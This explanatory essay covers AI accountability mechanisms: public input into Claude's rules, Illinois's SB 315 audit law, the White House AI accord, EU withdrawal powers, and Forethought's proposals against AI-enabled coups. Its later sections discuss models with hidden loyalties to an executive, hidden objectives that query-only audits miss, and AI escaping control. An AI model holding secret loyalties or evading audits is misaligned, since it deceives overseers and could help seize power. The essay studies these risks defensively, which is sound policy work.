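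### Asking the public about Claude's rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis, the platform behind vTaiwan, and cast more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100 statements. Researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution" and trained an experimental model on it.

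The researchers estimated that about half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Public input did not seem to make the model less useful. The model trained on the public's rules did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on the company's rules, and it showed less social bias.

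But Anthropic did not adopt the public constitution. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3. The company had chosen the question, removed unsuitable statements, edited the rest and decided what to use. Critics reasonably object that this was market research with a democratic method, because the participants could not make the company follow their advice or explain why it had rejected it.

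Anthropic could answer that 1,000 Americans had no authority to bind Claude's users either, many of whom live outside the United States. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as binding. But the company could keep the final say and still promise, before the next consultation, to adopt every rule that reaches a stated level of support or publish its reasons for refusing.

### Are legislatures too slow?

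In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that in four years, AI models went from struggling to write a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress partly fits the comparison. By September, it was considering several AI safety bills and a permanent ban on superintelligence, but it had not passed a mandatory national framework.

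Companies have contributed to the delay, however. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accuses technology companies of paying lobbyists to work against the positions they take in public. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Anthropic faced a similar charge in October, when a draft bill it was promoting in Congress became public. One of its main lobbyists then promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal law would override state laws. Amodei now says federal rules should be a minimum that states may exceed. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the companies will capture their regulators. Capture usually happens over years and out of sight, he argues, and the public is watching the AI debate closely.

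Slowness also explains less than it seems to, because the government can act quickly when it wants to. In June, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline without waiting for a new law. In September, Bessent said that slowing down would be a mistake, not that Washington needed more time. A company that disagrees with an elected government's decision cannot justify acting alone on the grounds that the government is slow to decide.

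If Anthropic delays its own model, it bears most of the loss itself, although patients may wait longer for treatments that AI could help discover. Moving faster than is safe puts other people at risk. A company therefore needs much less public authority to slow itself down than to speed up, and the claim that legislatures are too slow supports voluntary restraint better than it supports pressing ahead.

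Congress could also delegate the decisions that must be made quickly, as it did for military bases. It would set the goal and the regulator's powers in advance, and the regulator would adjust the limits as models improved. Amodei's proposal takes this form, but lets the regulator decide how capable a model must be before the rules apply. Companies would have a strong reason to lobby over that threshold because it would determine which of them face the rules.

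## Audits, accords and other checks on those who control AI

By early December 2026 Congress had still not required AI companies to let outsiders check their work, but Illinois had. Its law SB 315, signed in July, will make the largest frontier AI companies hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. President Trump chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September he and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal controls and outside audits. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of any kind.)

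### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It deals with "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping someone make a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

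In the Senate's text of the bill, the audit works as follows:

1. The company publishes a safety framework. It sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and explains what it will do when a model reaches them.
2. Each year it hires an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
3. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may insist that they stay on its premises and forbid note-taking.
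4. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material lapses and assesses its internal controls.
5. Within 30 days the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.
6. The attorney general can sue over violations. The penalty is at most $1 million for the first and $3 million for each one after that.

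Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the same audits in the signed act. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, calls the act the first American law to require them. Whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The weakest point is that each company writes the standard it must meet. Suppose one company promises extra safeguards for any model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon, while another promises them only for models that could help an expert. If both build a model that helps beginners and neither adds the safeguards, the first has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty, while the second passes its audit. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. They must publish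 any major change to the framework and justify it within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a promise gets weaker.

The company also decides what to redact, if it can justify the redaction by trade secrets, security or public safety. Even the attorney general's right to see the audit report is subject to these redactions. (The bill exempts unredacted copies in officials' hands from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.)

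The penalties are small. A $3 million penalty is about half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. Bad publicity might cost it more, and someone harmed by a model could try to use a published audit as evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

In addition to the audit, companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are in imminent danger. The largest companies must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, the models that outsiders would otherwise know least about.

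### What the accord promises

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

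Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. The text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The administration also set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

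On 3 December officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026) reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that standards for auditing the controls still have to be developed. The companies could therefore hire auditors before anyone has settled what the audits should check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees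 a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. This is a good question, although her firm sells AI audits and might gain from stricter rules.

| | Illinois's SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report incidents | Monitor models, check the monitoring, fix problems |
| Who checks | An auditor the company hires | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, a board committee |
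| Who sees the result | The public and state officials, with redactions | The board committee |
| Cost of a breach | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million each time | None in law |
| Outside audits begin | 2028 | Companies to hire auditors by the end of 2026 |
| Who can end it | The legislature, or Congress by overriding state law | Each company, for itself |

The accord's best feature is its speed, since its auditors should start at least a year before those in Illinois. It could also give companies and auditors useful practice. But nothing in the four layers requires a company to show the auditor's findings to anyone outside, so voters and legislators may not learn whether the practice went well. A company can also easily drop a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

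Both arrangements let the company choose its auditor. Illinois bans financial interests between company and auditor, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The state could remove that reason by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a fee on the industry.

### Licensed auditors and the power to withdraw a model

Two California bills from 2025 proposed different ways to improve the quality of checks on AI. Under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with the state, which would also collect reports of their misconduct. Under SB 813, private bodies approved by the state would certify developers. The original version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but it could also lead certifiers to compete for customers by being lenient.

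Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw one, a power that neither Illinois nor the accord provides. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it is less certain to apply to one that an American company keeps for its own use.

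### Rules that forbid AI to help seize power

A company could comply with SB 315 and the accord while its most powerful models secretly served one person. The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk does not mention a seizure of power, and it excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". The accord's promise to monitor "alignment" might cover hidden loyalties, but only if a company chose to read it that way.

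Forethought proposes checks aimed directly at an AI-enabled coup, starting with published rules against helping with one. A company can put such rules in the document that describes how its models should behave, train the models to follow it, and write the rules into its contracts with governments. The rules would restrain officials who use the models as well as the company's own staff.

A model may not detect that it is helping with a coup, because some of the work would look like ordinary lobbying or security research and the pattern might appear only over many conversations. Forethought therefore recommends that companies keep logs and review them with information about each user's job. Senior staff could also use a version of the model without its restrictions, so access to it should require several people's permission.

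A company can rewrite its own rules at any time. Forethought expected contracts to be more durable than company rules because a government cannot change a contract's terms alone. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that this protection is limited. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms, but it could turn to other suppliers and restrict its contractors' use of Claude. A law would be harder to remove than a contract, but it would also be harder to put in place.

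### AI that obeys the law

Another proposal is to train AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them. If AI replaces soldiers and officials, this would restore some of the protection that their refusals provide today. It would restrain a head of state in particular.

A rule that AI systems obey only lawful orders is hardest to apply when it matters most. Suppose two people each claim to be the lawful president after a disputed election, and both give orders to the same military AI. If the system chooses between them, it decides the dispute. If it refuses both, it helps whoever already controls the government buildings. Waiting for a court's ruling is safer, provided the courts are still independent. A ruler with a loyal legislature could also change the law to make an order lawful before giving it.

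Forethought suggests two further safeguards that require less legal judgement. Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons could require approval from several officials, so that no one person commands enough of them to stage a coup. More speculatively, such weapons could be barred from firing on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any human uprising. Outsiders could test that rule more easily than a general instruction to obey the constitution.

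### Looking for hidden loyalties

An auditor who only asks a model questions may not discover whom it serves. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. Auditors therefore need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the code and records of how the company built it. The restrictions that Illinois allows, such as a ban on copying, could make such a thorough audit very difficult.

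These audits would restrain company executives, who are best placed to plant a loyalty in a model. But if one company is far ahead of the rest, only its own AI may be able to find what it has hidden. The company could also change a model after the audit. The auditor could detect this by keeping a digital fingerprint of the version it checked, which would not match an altered model.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers inside the company

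Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit outside evaluators. An evaluator working inside a company can see unreleased models, talk to staff and notice a change of plan months before an annual auditor would. But the evaluators are there by invitation, a problem that a legal right of entry would address. They may also come to share the company's outlook or hope for a job there. Fixed terms and a ban on joining the company soon afterwards would reduce that risk.

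Employees see more of a company's work than visiting outsiders do. Illinois will forbid companies from punishing staff who are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. These staff can report to the attorney general, the emergency agency or federal authorities. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the report.

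Suppose a safety engineer discovers that the chief executive has ordered a model to favour his own interests. The act may not protect her if she reports it, because its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and escape from control, but not secret obedience to an executive. If the company's published framework promised to audit models for hidden loyalties and it skipped the audit, she could report a violation of the act. The framework's wording would then decide whether the law protected her. (Illinois's general whistleblower law might also help.)

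If AI did engineers' jobs, there might be no one left to report an order to help with a coup. Forethought suggests training AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for such help. This could replace the reports engineers might have made, but false alarms might expose innocent users, and the person who trains the system could remove the feature.

### Several suppliers

Forethought also wants governments to buy AI for the armed forces and other critical systems from several companies. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5 per cent chance of selling a system with a hidden loyalty. With three suppliers, the chance that all three systems are compromised is 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. Using three suppliers is therefore safer only if no single system could stage a coup and the uncompromised systems can detect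 or stop the others.

A government's AI suppliers also have to be independent of one another. Forethought warns that several companies may build their products with AI from the same project, which would leave a single point of failure. Having more suppliers also doesn't restrain a head of state whom all the systems obey, and a government that finds the arrangement inconvenient can go back to buying from one supplier.

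### Capable AI for the people who check

Legislators, judges and auditors may have to question people who have much better AI than they do. Forethought recommends giving the public access to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. If that is too dangerous, companies should at least share it with auditors and with representatives of all the main parties.

A committee with such a system could compare thousands of contracts in the time it now takes to read a few, but it would still need accurate records. When the Department of Veterans Affairs sent Congress a list of contracts it wrongly said it had ended, a better model could have found suspicious entries but not the true figures. Companies could also give overseers a weaker version of the system than their own staff use, so an auditor would need to compare the two.

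The table rates each check on the three conditions in Bovens's definition of accountability and on whether the people it restrains can remove it. The ratings are judgements about how each check would work if its designers carried it out as proposed.

| Check | Gives a forum information? | Lets the forum ask questions? | Allows consequences? | Can those it restrains remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
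| SB 315 audits | Yes, with redactions | Partly | Yes, but small | No, though they can weaken their own frameworks |
| White House accord | Only inside the company | Only inside the company | Only inside the company | Yes |
| Published rules for AI | Yes | No | No | The company can |
| AI that obeys the law | No | No | No, but it can block an illegal order | Whoever controls its training can |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Yes | Yes | Only if someone can stop the model | Yes, unless a law requires them |
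| Evaluators in companies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless a law requires them |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Partly | Yes, through courts and regulators | Not without changing the law |
| Several suppliers | No | No | Yes, the buyer can switch | A government can |
| AI for legislatures, courts and auditors | Yes, if they have the records | Yes | Only through powers they already have | A company can withdraw access |

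Most of these checks produce information, but few give anyone the power to act on it. Auditors and evaluators in particular depend on a regulator or court to stop a model.

A check that a leader can remove may still be useful. Forethought argues that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and that even a removable obstacle could deter them. Removing it would also warn everyone else, as long as outsiders had a right to be told. The Illinois rule on publishing changes to a safety framework gives them a limited version of that right.

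### How binding is public participation?

A public body could also share in making decisions instead of checking them afterwards. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents the Democracy Levels framework, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The framework grades how much authority a company or other decision-maker has given to a democratic process, such as an election or an assembly chosen by lot. The paper uses the example of rules on how far an AI system may go in persuading people.

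| Level | Role of the democratic process | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes the rules |
| L1 | It advises | An assembly makes recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | It makes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it by a procedure or criteria set in advance | The assembly writes the rules, and the company may change them on stated grounds |
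| L3 | It makes a binding decision | The company must adopt the rules unless an agreed procedure finds them unworkable |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically under agreed conditions | An assembly meets whenever the company is about to deploy a new model |
| L5 | It also decides when and how such processes take place | Public bodies that check one another decide when to revise the rules |

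One company can be at different levels for different decisions. It might let an assembly make binding rules for a model's behaviour but keep a veto over release dates. Authority can also be temporary, lasting, for example, two years or until a model passes a particular test.

Anthropic's consultation of 1,000 Americans about Claude's rules was at L1, because the company could use or ignore the results. It would have reached L2 if the company had promised to adopt every popular rule except those that met published grounds for refusal. The base-closure lists also took effect by default, but an elected legislature held the veto.

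A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, a binding process may commit a company to a bad decision, so they also assess the quality of the process, whether the company can bind itself to the result, and whether the public trusts it. Whether a company can bind itself matters most when it has a record of changing its commitments. An L3 process that the company can cancel next year may give the public less power than an L2 process written into law.

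The levels measure how much power moves, not how well the process treats a minority. An assembly with binding authority could still impose a loss of 1,500 on each of ten people so that 990 others could gain 10 each. To prevent this, the assembly would need a separate rule on compensation or rights.

### An emergency mandate for a small team

A legislature can also temporarily delegate power to a small group without giving up control of it. Suppose an AI system discovers a dangerous flaw in the control software of 2,000 water plants, and engineers expect attackers to find it within three months. Most plants can install the repair without shutting down, but twenty small towns would have to shut their plants for a week, at a cost of $2 million each. Under the ordinary procedure, each town could delay the repair for months.

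The legislature could give 12 people and an AI workforce the power to act, on these terms:

- **Purpose:** The team may order plants to install this repair and may close a plant for up to ten days. It has no police powers.
- **Expiry:** Its authority ends after 60 days unless the legislature votes to renew it.
- **Log:** Each order goes into a record that the team cannot edit, with the reasons, the instructions to the AI and the name of the person who approved it.
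- **Auditor:** The legislature appoints an outside auditor with the opposition's agreement. The auditor reports every week to a committee of all parties.
- **Early end:** The legislature can end the mandate at any time. A separate agency controls the team's computers and cuts off its access when the mandate ends.
- **Compensation:** The state pays the 20 towns. If 40 million people use the 2,000 plants, the $40 million comes to $1 each.

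The team can act within hours because it does not need the towns' consent, but it cannot choose its own task or extend its term. The log provides information, the committee can ask questions, and the legislature can impose consequences.

The auditor could not check all 2,000 orders in time. Reviewing a random sample of 200 at two hours each takes 400 hours, or one week's work for ten people. If 20 of the orders are improper, the sample has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one is improper, the chance is 10 per cent. The auditor should therefore review all 20 closures as well as the sample, since the closures can do the most harm.

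A mandate's expiry date may matter more than the legislature's power to end it early. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end a national emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and Congress could not get the two-thirds majority needed to override him. A short mandate that only the legislature can renew avoids this problem because it ends if the legislature does nothing, whereas under the base-closure law the closures go ahead if Congress does nothing.

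Frightened legislators might still renew the mandate repeatedly, or define it by a broad goal such as "protect the water supply", which could justify almost anything, instead of a specific task such as "install this repair". Ending the mandate also cannot undo permanent damage, so a judge should have to approve any irreversible step beforehand. If the danger might arrive within days, the legislature would have to pass the terms in advance and specify the evidence that would bring them into force.

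These terms suit a team that has a limited task and depends on others for its computers and legal authority. They would not restrain a project able to carry out a pivotal act, because nobody could be sure of cutting it off.

### Could oversight help a government seize power?

Some of these checks give officials early access to powerful models or let them block a model's release. A government could misuse either power. A ruler might use early access to learn what the best AI can do before anyone else knows, and a regulator could threaten to block a release unless the company did the ruler a favour.

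Officials can treat AI companies unfairly even when regulation is weak. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for companies to share new models with the government. He had cancelled an earlier signing because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Fortune (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that the order states it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Yet the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline the same month. In August, Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government was not publishing its rules for frontier models. Even in a voluntary system, a company that cannot read the rules has little defence against an official who applies them unfairly.

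The objection is strongest against powers that let officials direct AI, because a coup requires someone to give a system orders. An auditor only needs to inspect the system. A regulator may also need to stop a dangerous model, and the law can limit that power by requiring published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal. These safeguards take time, so the law might allow a short emergency ban that lapses unless a court confirms it.

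It also helps to divide oversight among bodies that do not answer to the same person. A president cannot dismiss the attorney general of Illinois, for example. Forethought wants legislators from every main party to receive information about frontier models, and advises against merging AI development into one national project unless other dangers make that necessary. If a government creates one anyway, Forethought wants courts and legislative committees to oversee it, and suggests that the legislature might approve its senior appointments.

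A company and a head of state are hardest to check when they cooperate, because each can protect the other from scrutiny. An employee who learned of such an arrangement could report it to the Illinois attorney general, but the act's exception for lawful federal activity might leave her unprotected if the administration claimed it was legal.
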